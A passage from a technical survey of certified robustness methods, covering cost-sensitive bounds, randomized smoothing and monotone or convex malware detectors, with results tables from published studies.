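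The method also reduced the robust cost when some errors were assigned higher costs than others. With the squared-difference costs for digits, the robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947 when only changes to a larger digit counted, and from 3.344 to 1.549 when only changes to a smaller digit counted. Both reductions exceed 50%. With the graded costs for CIFAR-10 vehicles, it fell by 26%, from 4.183 to 3.095.

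Zhang and Evans also varied the attacker's budget in two tasks, one with the digit 9 as the seed class and the other with dogs. The cost-sensitive network did better at every budget they tried, and its advantage grew as the budget rose.

### How much of the gain comes from the costs?

The two networks in each comparison differ in more than the cost matrix. Unlike Wong and Kolter's loss, the new objective has a term for accuracy on unaltered images and a constant, α, that balances that accuracy against robustness. Zhang and Evans tried five values of α for each digit task, then several more around the best one, and kept the network with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error on validation images. They chose the baseline, which had no α to tune, for its overall robust error.

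A better control would be a network trained with the new objective, with every cost set to 1 and α tuned separately for each task. The published comparisons don't include such a network, so they don't show how well it would have done.

I doubt the cost matrix contributed much to the improved accuracy on unaltered photographs. The added term directly rewards that accuracy, and a network trained for overall robustness might have gained as much from it. The term is a weaker explanation for the fall in robust error, because it takes no account of attacks. If the term and the tuning had helped every digit task about equally, they could explain at most a reduction of about 28% in each, since the even-digit task had the smallest reduction in the table, at 28%. The costs would then explain most of the 90% reduction for 4 → 9, but the term and the tuning could still explain nearly all the gain in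 the tasks that cover half the matrix.

The comparison also leaves out what happened to the errors that didn't count. For the matrices of zeros and ones, Zhang and Evans report the clean error and the cost-sensitive robust error. They show full tables of pairwise errors only for networks trained with graded costs.

The gap matters because training can easily reduce one direction of error by increasing the other. The constants b_k in a network's last layer enter the bounds directly, so raising the constant for class 4 by 0.5 raises its guaranteed lead over class 9 by 0.5 for every image of a 4, and lowers class 9's guaranteed lead over class 4 by the same amount for every image of a 9. Training that rewards only protection against 4 → 9 will keep raising this constant until the increase in the ordinary loss, which is computed only on unaltered images, outweighs the gain. The network that cut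 4 → 9 error to 1.02% may therefore have a 9 → 4 error well above the baseline's 10%.

Anyone who isn't sure that 9 → 4 is harmless would want to see that cell, and computing it takes only one more bound for each image of a 9.

### Guarantees that allow some confusions

Another way to prove robustness against chosen errors is to list the classes that the network may confuse. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) group these classes into affinity sets. An image passes if the network's one or few top-scoring classes all belong to the same affinity set and provably outscore every other class under every perturbation within the budget.

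Their check looks much like the one for a linear classifier. For each pair of classes, they compute a ceiling on how fast the difference between the two scores can change as the input changes, and this ceiling takes the place of the dual norm. The network rejects any input that fails. These are their results for an L2 budget of 0.141, including some on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use:

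| Data | Confusions allowed | Correct and proved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | None | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Any class with highway or river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | The same, and annual with permanent crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes in the same group of five | 32.3% | 59.9% |

Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that some of this gain comes from a more lenient test. An image of a road beside a river now passes even if the network can't reliably distinguish the two.

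Affinity sets are less flexible than a cost matrix because they treat both directions of an error the same. If stop signs and speed-limit signs share a set, the guarantee permits either to be mistaken for the other. However, the affinity-set check doesn't require the true class. Zhang and Evans's proofs start from labelled test images, whereas a car on the road has only the label its network has just produced.

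A cost matrix can still be useful there if the check runs from the predicted label back to the possible true one. Suppose the network labels a sign as a speed limit, and the bound proves that "speed limit" scores higher than "stop" for every image within the budget. Then none of those images gets the label "stop", so the sign can't be an altered version of a stop sign that the network would have classified correctly. A sign that fails the check may still be genuine. Wong and Kolter describe the same compromise for new inputs in general, where their method detects every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag some harmless inputs.

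### Larger networks and exact answers

Zhang and Evans trained only small networks. In the worst case, the time to compute the original bounds grows with the square of the network's size. For photographs, they sped up training with an approximation based on random projections, which gave slightly worse results than the original bounds when they could compare the two. They describe their models as toys and say the method needs considerable progress before anyone could apply it to realistic problems. Xin and colleagues, who later compared it with their own method, call it infeasible for larger images such as those of skin lesions.

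Exact verifiers avoid loose bounds but have also had trouble with large networks. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) used one in *DeepSafe* to prove what they call targeted robustness, meaning that no input in a region gets a specific wrong label. Their example is a car's network that must never classify a green light as red or a red light as green, but may classify green as yellow. They grouped inputs with the same label into tight clusters, then checked the region around each cluster for one wrong label at a time. Some regions were safe from every wrong label and others only from particular ones.

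One of their test cases was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five instructions, from "hard left" to "hard right". Leino and Fredrikson report that the successful proofs took 7.6 hours on average and that 16% of the attempts ran out of time after 12 hours. They trained their own network on a synthetic version of the task, allowing confusion only between neighbouring instructions, and could check a batch of inputs in milliseconds. The network rejected 19.5% of the inputs. The check is fast because the network was built for it, whereas an exact verifier can work on an existing network.

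Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current ones in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from linear bounds related to Wong and Kolter's. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example of the two units that cancel, splitting their shared input into positive and negative values would be enough. Neither half then needs the triangles, and the lead is 0.3 in both.

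These tools can already handle chosen errors. A user describes what would count as a failure, and the tool proves that no input in the region fits the description, produces one that does, or runs out of time. For overall robustness, the description lists one alternative for each wrong class, so a developer can leave out the harmless ones. Each alternative can also combine several conditions, such as "speed limit scores above stop and above yield". This describes an input that gets the label "speed limit", which is stricter than Zhang and Evans's test of whether "speed limit" can outscore "stop".

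An exact verifier could therefore show how many of the baseline's 99 unproved 4s an attacker can turn into 9s. Its proofs would still have a small gap, because many of these tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for supposed failures very close to the boundary between two classes.

Leaving out harmless targets also saves time. An example in the competition's rules allows 3.6 minutes per question. At that limit, testing all 982 of the 4s against the label 9 would take at most 59 hours, while testing each of the 10,000 digits against its nine wrong labels could take 225 days on one machine.

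## Proving robustness to chosen errors by adding random noise

Convex bounds have to track a perturbation through every layer of a network, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works at any size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs and certified correct labels for 49% of them against every L2 change smaller than 0.5. No other kind of certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet.

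### A vote among noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, a program adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs each copy through the base classifier, and chooses the most common label. This voting procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

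Each number in the image changes by a random amount drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of about 28. An attacker limited to a change of L2 length 0.5 moves the image far less than the noise does. The noisy copies of the altered image therefore look much like those of the original, and the vote can't change much.

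Let p_k be the share of all possible noisy copies that the base classifier labels k. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the new share of class k lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k) − r/σ)  and  Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k) + r/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The formula resembles the one for concentration because half-spaces are the extreme case here too. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with the same share for a class, an attack shifts the vote most if the boundary is flat and at right angles to the attack. The bound therefore holds whatever the network looks like inside.

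The leading class A stays ahead of class B as long as A's lowest possible share is above B's highest, which works out as

r < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

If B is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the standard certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares alone.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, even for a base classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 correctly classified 67% of the unaltered images. With σ = 1, it correctly classified only 44%, but 12% of the images had correct labels certified at a radius of 3.

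### A radius for each wrong class

The formula does not require B to be the runner-up. In *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Backes and Zhang (2023) used this to certify robustness against only the errors that matter. The 2025 paper on skin lesions is a later version of the same work. B is the costly target with the most votes for a groupwise radius, and one named target for a pairwise radius.

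Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier gives the true class 60% of the votes, a harmless runner-up 30%, a harmful target 5%, and other harmless classes the remaining 5%. The two radii are:

Standard: 0.25 × [Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.30)] = 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19

Against the harmful target: 0.25 × [Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)] = 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645) = 0.47

The limits on the vote shares show what happens in between:

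| Size of the change | True class, at least | Runner-up, at most | Harmful target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 53% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 68% | 26% |

At 0.3, the runner-up may overtake the true class, so the label may change, but not to the harmful target, which still has fewer votes than the true class. At 0.5, this argument no longer rules out a change to the harmful target.

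Even 0.47 is a conservative bound, because the harmful target also has to beat the runner-up. The true class and the runner-up start with 90% of the votes between them, and the same limits apply to that total. One of the two always has at least half of it, so the harmful target can't win until the change reaches about 0.54. This calculation is not in the paper.

Xin and colleagues prove that the groupwise radius is never smaller than the standard one, and that the two are equal if every wrong class is costly. A pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise radius of any group that contains the target. Each step compares the top class with fewer other classes, so the strongest of them can't be stronger than before. The theorem applies only if the smoothed classifier doesn't already give the unaltered image a costly label, because otherwise the costly error has already happened.

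With two classes, the only rival class has a share of 1 − p_A, so all three radii equal σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The developer of a two-class malware detector therefore gains nothing by switching from the standard radius to a cost-sensitive one.

### Estimating the votes

Computing the exact shares would take infinitely many noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from a sample. They use 100 copies to guess the leading class, then 100,000 new ones to count its votes. From this count they compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, a value that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence. They assume that the runner-up gets all the other votes instead of estimating its share separately. If the lower limit is not above one half, the program abstains.

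This shortcut is too pessimistic about a rare target. In the example above, it would allow the harmful target up to 40% of the votes instead of 5%, and the radius would shrink to about 0.13. Xin and colleagues therefore compute two radii from the same counts:

1. The standard radius, with a confidence level of 1 − α for p_A. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.
2. A cost-sensitive radius, which splits the permitted risk of error. The lower limit for p_A gets half of α, and the upper limits for the costly targets share the other half equally.

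The program returns the larger radius. In the example, 100,000 samples would give a radius of about 0.466 against the harmful target, so sampling reduces the radius by less than 0.01. The standard radius can be larger if the runner-up is itself a harmful class and has nearly all the remaining votes, which happened in fewer than 20% of cases.

Each radius is valid at the stated confidence by itself, but choosing the larger one could raise the chance of error to as much as 1.5α, or 0.15% instead of 0.1%, because either radius could be wrong. The increase hardly matters for one image, but over 10,000 images even the 0.1% rate allows about ten false certificates on average.

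The program must also check the label it returns with the radius. A smoothed classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence has a large standard radius around that wrong label.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds, which comes to about 42 hours for the whole test set. Once the votes are counted, though, computing the radius for every target takes almost no extra time. One batch of noisy copies is enough to fill in a whole row of the pairwise table, whereas an exact verifier has to solve a new problem for each target. Xin and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, though only a few errors matter in most uses.

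In use, a smoothed classifier predicts from far fewer copies, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can force abstentions by making two classes nearly tie, even inside the certified radius. A cost matrix has no column for abstentions, so a car maker would have to decide separately what a car does when its classifier abstains on a sign.

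### Training for the errors that matter

The certificate is only as good as the votes, and training can change the votes. Xin and colleagues' method, Margin-CS, builds on MACER, an earlier method that trains a network to enlarge its certified radii directly. Margin-CS divides the images into sensitive ones, whose seed class has some costly target, and ordinary ones. It then minimizes

classification loss + λ × (margin loss on ordinary images) + λ × (margin loss on sensitive images)

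For an image with radius r, the margin loss is u − r if r lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and zero otherwise. Training therefore pushes a radius in this range up until it reaches u, after which the image no longer contributes to this loss.

The limits differ for the two kinds of image. For ordinary images, the range starts at zero, so this term excludes any image that the network already gets wrong. For sensitive images, the range extends as far below zero as above it, so the term includes misclassified images too. The upper limit for sensitive images is also four times as high in the main experiments (16 against 4), so training continues to enlarge their radii after it has stopped enlarging those of ordinary images.

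Xin and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 with cats as the only sensitive class. MACER certified 18.9% of the cats. Including the mislabelled cats raised this to 33.8%, and setting separate upper limits raised it to 58.3%. Accuracy stayed between 64.7% and 66.1%. MACER certified 27.3% in the main experiment, so the gain from including the mislabelled cats may be smaller than it appears here.

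Raising the weight λ from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22% to 81%, but accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Xin and colleagues chose λ = 3.

The cost-sensitive radius compares the costly target with the class the network ranks highest, which need not be the true one. When only one pair is costly, such as mistaking a cat for a dog, a network can therefore get a large radius by confidently classifying a cat as a frog. For such cost matrices, Xin and colleagues apply the ordinary margin term to every image, so that the network is also trained to classify cats correctly.

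### Cats, dogs and the source of the gain

The main experiments on CIFAR-10 use σ = 0.5 and an L2 budget of 0.5. They compare Margin-CS with plain training on noisy images and with SmoothAdv, which is adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. Xin and colleagues also ran a version of SmoothAdv that gives sensitive images more weight in the loss. These are the shares of cat images certified against the errors that count:

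| Training | Cat → dog | Cat → bird, deer or dog | Cat → any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 50.4% | 33.6% | 22.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 57.1% | 38.7% | 27.1% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 80.4% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Margin-CS | 92.4% | 82.2% | 62.8% |

Accuracy over all ten classes was between 64.9% and 67.6% throughout. For cat → dog, it was 66.9% with SmoothAdv and 67.3% with Margin-CS.

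The row for noisy images shows the effect of narrowing the claim without any special training. The certified share more than doubles from the last column to the first, although the classifier is the same.

The certified share in the first column rises by 35.3 points from SmoothAdv to Margin-CS. Simple reweighting accounts for 23.3 of these points, about two thirds, and the margin loss for the other 12. With birds and deer as the sensitive classes, reweighted SmoothAdv did as well as Margin-CS (47.1% against 46.8%).

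Under the 2023 definition, a cat labelled as a frog counts as safe from being called a dog, so the 92.4% may include cats that the classifier fails to recognise. The 2025 version gives every mislabelled image a radius of zero but reports the same 92.4%, so it is unclear which rule produced the figure.

Margin-CS protected cats partly by shifting errors onto other classes. When every error on cats counted, it reduced the share of unaltered cat images that the classifier got wrong from 40.1% with MACER to 11.1%. But the share of dogs it called cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%, which raised its total error on dogs from 31.0% to 53.5%, even though it mistook fewer of them for anything else. Benz and colleagues' experiment with heavily weighted cats suggested this side effect, and the labels assigned to the dogs here confirm it. A sign reader trained this way to protect stop signs might mistake more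 of the other signs for stop signs, and the unnecessary braking could also cause harm.

### Compared with convex bounds

Xin and colleagues adapted Zhang and Evans's convex method to L2 changes and tried it on the same task, cat → dog. It ran out of memory at a budget of 0.5, so they report its result at 0.25. They also tested Margin-CS at 0.25 in a separate experiment, which allows a comparison at the same budget:

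| Method | L2 budget | Accuracy | Certified, cat → dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex bounds | 0.25 | 48.0% | 94.4% |
| Margin-CS | 0.25 | 80.9% | 93.5% |
| Margin-CS | 0.5 | 67.3% | 92.4% |

The certified shares at 0.25 are nearly equal, but the smoothed classifier is right about far more images overall. Part of the difference arises because training for convex bounds tends to drive many of a network's weights to zero, as Cohen and colleagues point out, while a smoothed classifier can use the full network. In their tests of overall robustness, smoothing beat convex bounds at all but the smallest radii, even with the same small network.

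The convex method still has advantages. Its proofs are certain, and its classifier needs one pass through the network per prediction instead of hundreds. It also handles L-infinity budgets directly, whereas an L2 radius of 0.5 is too small to cover the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

Of the two approaches, only smoothing has been applied to ImageNet. With street signs as the sensitive class, Margin-CS certified 84% of them, compared with 70% for SmoothAdv and 76% for its reweighted version. Margin-CS's overall accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 57.1% for plain SmoothAdv. For traffic lights, reweighted SmoothAdv certified 78% and Margin-CS 76%, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is about one image.

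### Skin lesions

HAM10k, the set of skin-lesion images, is the most realistic of these tests. It has only two classes, so with a majority vote any gain has to come from training. Xin and colleagues report that the certified share at a radius of 0.5 was 34.4% with Margin-CS and 21.1% with MACER. They also report that recall, the share of malignant lesions the classifier finds without an attack, was 41.3% with Margin-CS and 25.0% with MACER.

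It is unclear which images the certified share covers. With the ten-to-one costs, both kinds of error count, so by the paper's definition every image is sensitive. But the figures fit only the malignant images. Most lesions in the data are benign, and a classifier that called everything benign would be certifiably correct on all of those, so it would be odd for a classifier with 83% accuracy to have certificates for only a third of all images. Both certified shares are also slightly below the matching recall, as expected if they cover only malignant lesions. In the 2023 version, false alarms had a cost of zero, and only malignant images counted. If only malignant images count here too, the ten-to-one ratio has no effect on the 34.4%.

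Margin-CS's gain came from recognising more malignant lesions. The lesions it recognised were no more likely to have a certificate than those MACER recognised. MACER had certificates for 84% of the malignant lesions it recognised (21.1 out of 25.0), and Margin-CS for 83% (34.4 out of 41.3).

A recall of 41.3% is far too low for clinical use, since the classifier misses about 59 of every 100 malignant lesions even without an attack. Its 83% accuracy is about what it would get by always answering "benign". The labels also need checking, because Xin and colleagues list dermatofibroma, which is normally benign, as malignant, and they list it twice, with 1,113 and 115 images. The larger group is presumably melanoma, which is missing from their list.

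There is another way to gain protection in one direction, which is to change the vote needed for a label. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) defines the certified radius for two classes with an adjustable threshold τ in place of one half. For an input flagged as unsafe, a lower threshold gives a larger radius. With Gaussian noise, a flag that gets a share p of the votes survives every change smaller than

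σ × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)]

With σ = 0.5 and a vote threshold of 1/11, the threshold that ten-to-one costs imply for probabilities, the classifier flags a malignant lesion that has 30% of its votes for "malignant", with a radius of 0.41. A majority vote would miss that lesion. However, the lower threshold means that a benign lesion with 5% of its votes for "malignant" keeps its label only up to a change of 0.15, down from 0.82. The share of votes is not the probability of cancer, so a clinic would have to choose the threshold from its own data. Comparing training methods at several thresholds would be more useful than comparing them only at a majority vote.

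### Cheaper certificates and other uses

Much of the 2026 work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation it requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random sampling with a direct calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report stronger certified robustness than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nearly a tenth of the computation per image and without training on noisy images. On two small embedded computers, certification was up to 494 times as fast. Their results are for overall robustness, but a method this fast would make it more practical to certify the classification of a road sign while a car is approaching it.

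Certificates against one named target are also used when the attacker changes the labels of training examples instead of the input. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) adapts a smoothing certificate to estimate how many labels an attacker must flip to move a prediction from its current class to a specific other class. The method needs this number for every target because it certifies a group of classifiers that vote, and the attacker must move enough votes to the same class to change the group's answer.

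For developers who don't know how harmful each error would be, *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) applies an idea close to Jin and colleagues' spectral penalty. It bounds the worst-class error of a smoothed classifier and penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the classifier's confusion matrix. Smoothed classifiers may need such a penalty more than others do. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work showing that smoothing shrinks the regions a classifier assigns to its classes, which makes accuracy more uneven across classes.

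*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes another way to save time, using quick proxy certificates that are calibrated against full ones, with a fallback to the full method. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs and not for each one, so the proxy could still fail often on one seed class. Someone who wanted to protect stop signs would need to calibrate the proxy on stop signs alone.

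## Detectors that need protection in one direction only

Specifying which error is harmful doesn't enlarge a two-class detector's radius under smoothing, but a different detector design can help. People who write malware, spam or fraudulent insurance claims want the detector to miss what they write, so a developer can look for a score that attackers can raise but not lower.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

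The easiest way to disguise malware is to add harmless-looking content to it. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature it finds in a program and flags any total of 2 or more. A malicious program has one feature with a weight of 3. If its author adds four features with a weight of −0.5 each, the total drops to 1 and the detector doesn't flag the program. If the detector had no negative weights, nothing the author added could bring the total below 3.

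A detector with this property is called monotone. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. The score f is monotone if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′

An attacker who can only raise features can't lower such a score, however many they raise. The guarantee therefore holds without a perturbation budget, but it depends on which features an attacker can lower.

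Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through 13 categories of features of Windows programs with this question in mind. They kept eight, and recoded some so that any easy change would raise the feature:

| Feature | Easy changes | How they coded it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Removing one, but not getting one from a trusted signer | 1 if the trusted signature is missing |
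| Packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) | Starting to use one, or switching to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Imported library | Adding one, or changing how the program loads it | 1 if the program loads it in any way |
| Number of files opened | Opening more | A separate feature for each power of two reached |
| Network addresses | Any change | Left out |

Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on older scans and tested them on newer ones. Averaged over five dates, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware and flagged 1.0% of the harmless programs. An ordinary detector caught 74.6% and flagged 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points in malware caught the "cost of security", but part of it may arise because the monotone detector used only about half of the 200,000 features that the ordinary one used.

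They also tried flagging a program if either a monotone detector or an ordinary one flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of the malware, with false alarms on 1.1% of harmless programs. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and attackers can't hide those programs by adding content. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, and attackers can evade it.

The best option depends on how much of the malware is disguised. If every disguised program gets past the ordinary detector, the pair catches more than the ordinary detector alone once a few per cent of the malware is disguised. The monotone detector alone, with its 62% detection rate, catches more than the pair only once about two thirds of the malware is disguised.

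### Networks without negative weights

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) built monotone neural networks by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. If every layer has only non-negative weights and uses ReLUs, raising an input can't lower any later value. The bias terms can still be negative, so the network classifies a file as harmless unless there is enough evidence against it.

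They tested this on MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. When they appended an unused section to malicious files, 95.4% of the files got past the ordinary network and 0.6% got past the non-negative one. Without an attack, the ordinary network missed 2.8% of malware and the non-negative one missed 11.2%.

The 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special "end of file" value, and training had made this value count slightly towards malware, probably because the malicious files were shorter on average. The added section replaced some of the padding, so adding bytes removed evidence of malware from the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's contribution at zero. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content.

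The same method worked on spam filters, but with a larger loss of accuracy. Adding seven words to each spam message was enough to get all of them past an ordinary filter trained on emails from 2006. Adding words could not help spam get past the non-negative filter, but that filter's accuracy was 82.6%, down from 96.5%. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 15% of legitimate messages, if the test set had the same proportion of spam as the whole collection.

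Every layer after the features has to be monotone. If adding a feature can lower an early layer's output, a last layer with non-negative weights passes that reduction on to the score. In *Mal2GCN*, a detector with two main parts became fully robust to added code only when both parts had non-negative weights.

The idea also works for detectors that watch a program run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in the program's log can only raise the probability of malware. Once the detector flags a program, the program therefore stays flagged, whatever harmless activity follows.

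### Edits that escape the guarantee

Microsoft notes that attackers can still evade a monotone model by removing malicious features. Fleshman and colleagues also exclude packing and rewriting the program. They argue that a defence against additions is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort. The amount of extra effort depends on the program. Ransomware has to read and write many files, but a program that calls one suspicious function may be able to call an equivalent one instead.

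A less obvious problem is that adding content can lower some features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a feature that records how often each byte value occurs, as a share of the total. Adding text made of other bytes lowers that share. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files for each detector. In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one:

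| Features | Network | AUC | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, a standard set of several thousand | Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone | 69.0% | 100% |

On the standard features, the monotone network was less accurate and less robust than the ordinary network. On the 40 features that are hard to lower, even the ordinary network withstood every attack, so this experiment supports careful feature selection more than it supports monotone networks. However, only the monotone network has a guarantee against untested attacks.

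Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one after some processing of its features. The theorem has limited use, because this processing can just sort the inputs by the detector's score. To find useful processing, they trained a layer on 1,033 examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers can replace one function call with an equivalent one, the layer can add the counts of the two calls so that the swap doesn't change the total. With this layer, a monotone network had an AUC of 93.0% on the standard features and withstood the attacks on 96.0% of files. The network's guarantee covers only the kinds of edit in the training examples.

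### Why monotone detectors miss more

A monotone detector can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, the detector must score it at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that this affects 32% of Android malware when detectors use the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when they use every feature, including those that first appear after training.

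Their own detector, MalSets, turns the text of each feature into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps the highest value found in the app, then combines these maximums using non-negative weights. Adding a feature to the app can't lower any of these maximums. The part that processes a single feature needs no constraint on its weights, so MalSets is less restricted than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

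Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, with new training examples every month. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of flagged apps that really are malware. The last column shows how often an attacker with full knowledge of the ordinary detector could hide malware that it had caught, by adding up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps:

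| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Ordinary version evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

None of the attacks hid any malware from the monotone versions. The monotone version of MalSets still scores about ten points lower than the ordinary version, but slightly higher than the ordinary versions of the older designs.

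Retraining on disguised apps can make up much of the difference. When Herzog and colleagues disguised all the malware and included it in the monthly training data, the ordinary version of their design scored 36.7%, close to the monotone version's 38.4%. The attacker could still hide 24.5% of the malware that the ordinary version caught. When the attacker kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling, the ordinary version scored 30.3%.

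A monotone detector also makes false alarms easier to cause. Anyone who can add content to a harmless file can raise its score, and the owner can't offset this by adding harmless content. This matters if someone gains from false alarms, such as a competitor who wants a company's mail to go to spam.

### A radius from one tangent plane

Monotone detectors allow additions of any size but no removals. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector that allows every kind of change up to a certain size. The detector flags an input x if the score g(φ(x)) is above zero. The feature map φ is a simple transformation of the input, and g is a convex function, which means its graph curves upwards, like a bowl.

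A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. The tangent plane at the original input therefore limits how far an attacker can lower the score. Let ∇g be the gradient of g at φ(x), which gives the slope of that plane, and let δ be the attacker's change. The proof takes three steps:

1. Because g lies above its tangent plane, g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).
2. The last term can't be lower than −‖∇g‖* × ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm from the section on convex bounds.
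3. The feature map moves by at most L × ‖δ‖, where L is its Lipschitz constant, a ceiling on how far its output moves for each unit of change in the input.

The new score is therefore at least g(φ(x)) − L × ‖∇g‖* × ‖δ‖. It stays above zero, and the input stays flagged, for every change smaller than

radius = g(φ(x)) / (L × ‖∇g‖*)

A score of 2, a constant of 1 and a dual norm of 0.05 give a radius of 2 / (1 × 0.05) = 40. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so if the budget is in that norm and the input is a list of bytes scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace any 39 bytes with any values and the file stays flagged.

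The tangent plane limits how low the score can go but not how high, so this argument gives no radius for a harmless file with a score of −2. To protect harmless files instead, a developer could train a convex score for "harmless".

Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by using ReLUs and allowing only non-negative weights between the hidden layers. Weights applied directly to the input can be negative, so the network, unlike a monotone detector, can use evidence that a file is harmless.

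Convexity also restricts which inputs the detector can classify as harmless. Without a feature map, these inputs must form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also classified as harmless. This works if the harmless inputs form a cluster with the malicious ones around it, but not if the malicious inputs are the ones in the middle. For photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues therefore also gave the network each pixel's distance from the average colour. They prove that a convex network could classify every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly without this feature map, but the one they trained without it reached only 73.4% accuracy.

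### Radii, run times and realistic edits

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on four pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs, and malware from Malimg, a collection of programs converted to greyscale images with one pixel per byte. For L1 changes, the method's radii were at least as large as those of the other methods on all four pairs, and on Malimg they were about a hundred times as large as those of smoothing. For L2 changes, they were generally slightly smaller than those of smoothing with Gaussian noise. For L-infinity changes, a network designed for that norm did much better on the digits and the clothes.

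The dual norm explains this pattern. It is the largest absolute value in the gradient for an L1 budget and the sum of the absolute values for an L-infinity budget. Suppose the score is 2 and each of the 262,144 pixels in a Malimg image has a gradient entry of 0.001. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives an L1 radius of 2 / 0.001 = 2,000, but an L-infinity radius of 2 / 262 = 0.008, or about two of the 255 steps of brightness.

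The radius takes one pass forwards through the network and one back, so it is very fast to compute. These are the average times in seconds for each input:

| Method | Malimg | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Smoothing with Gaussian noise | 111.9 | 5.8 |
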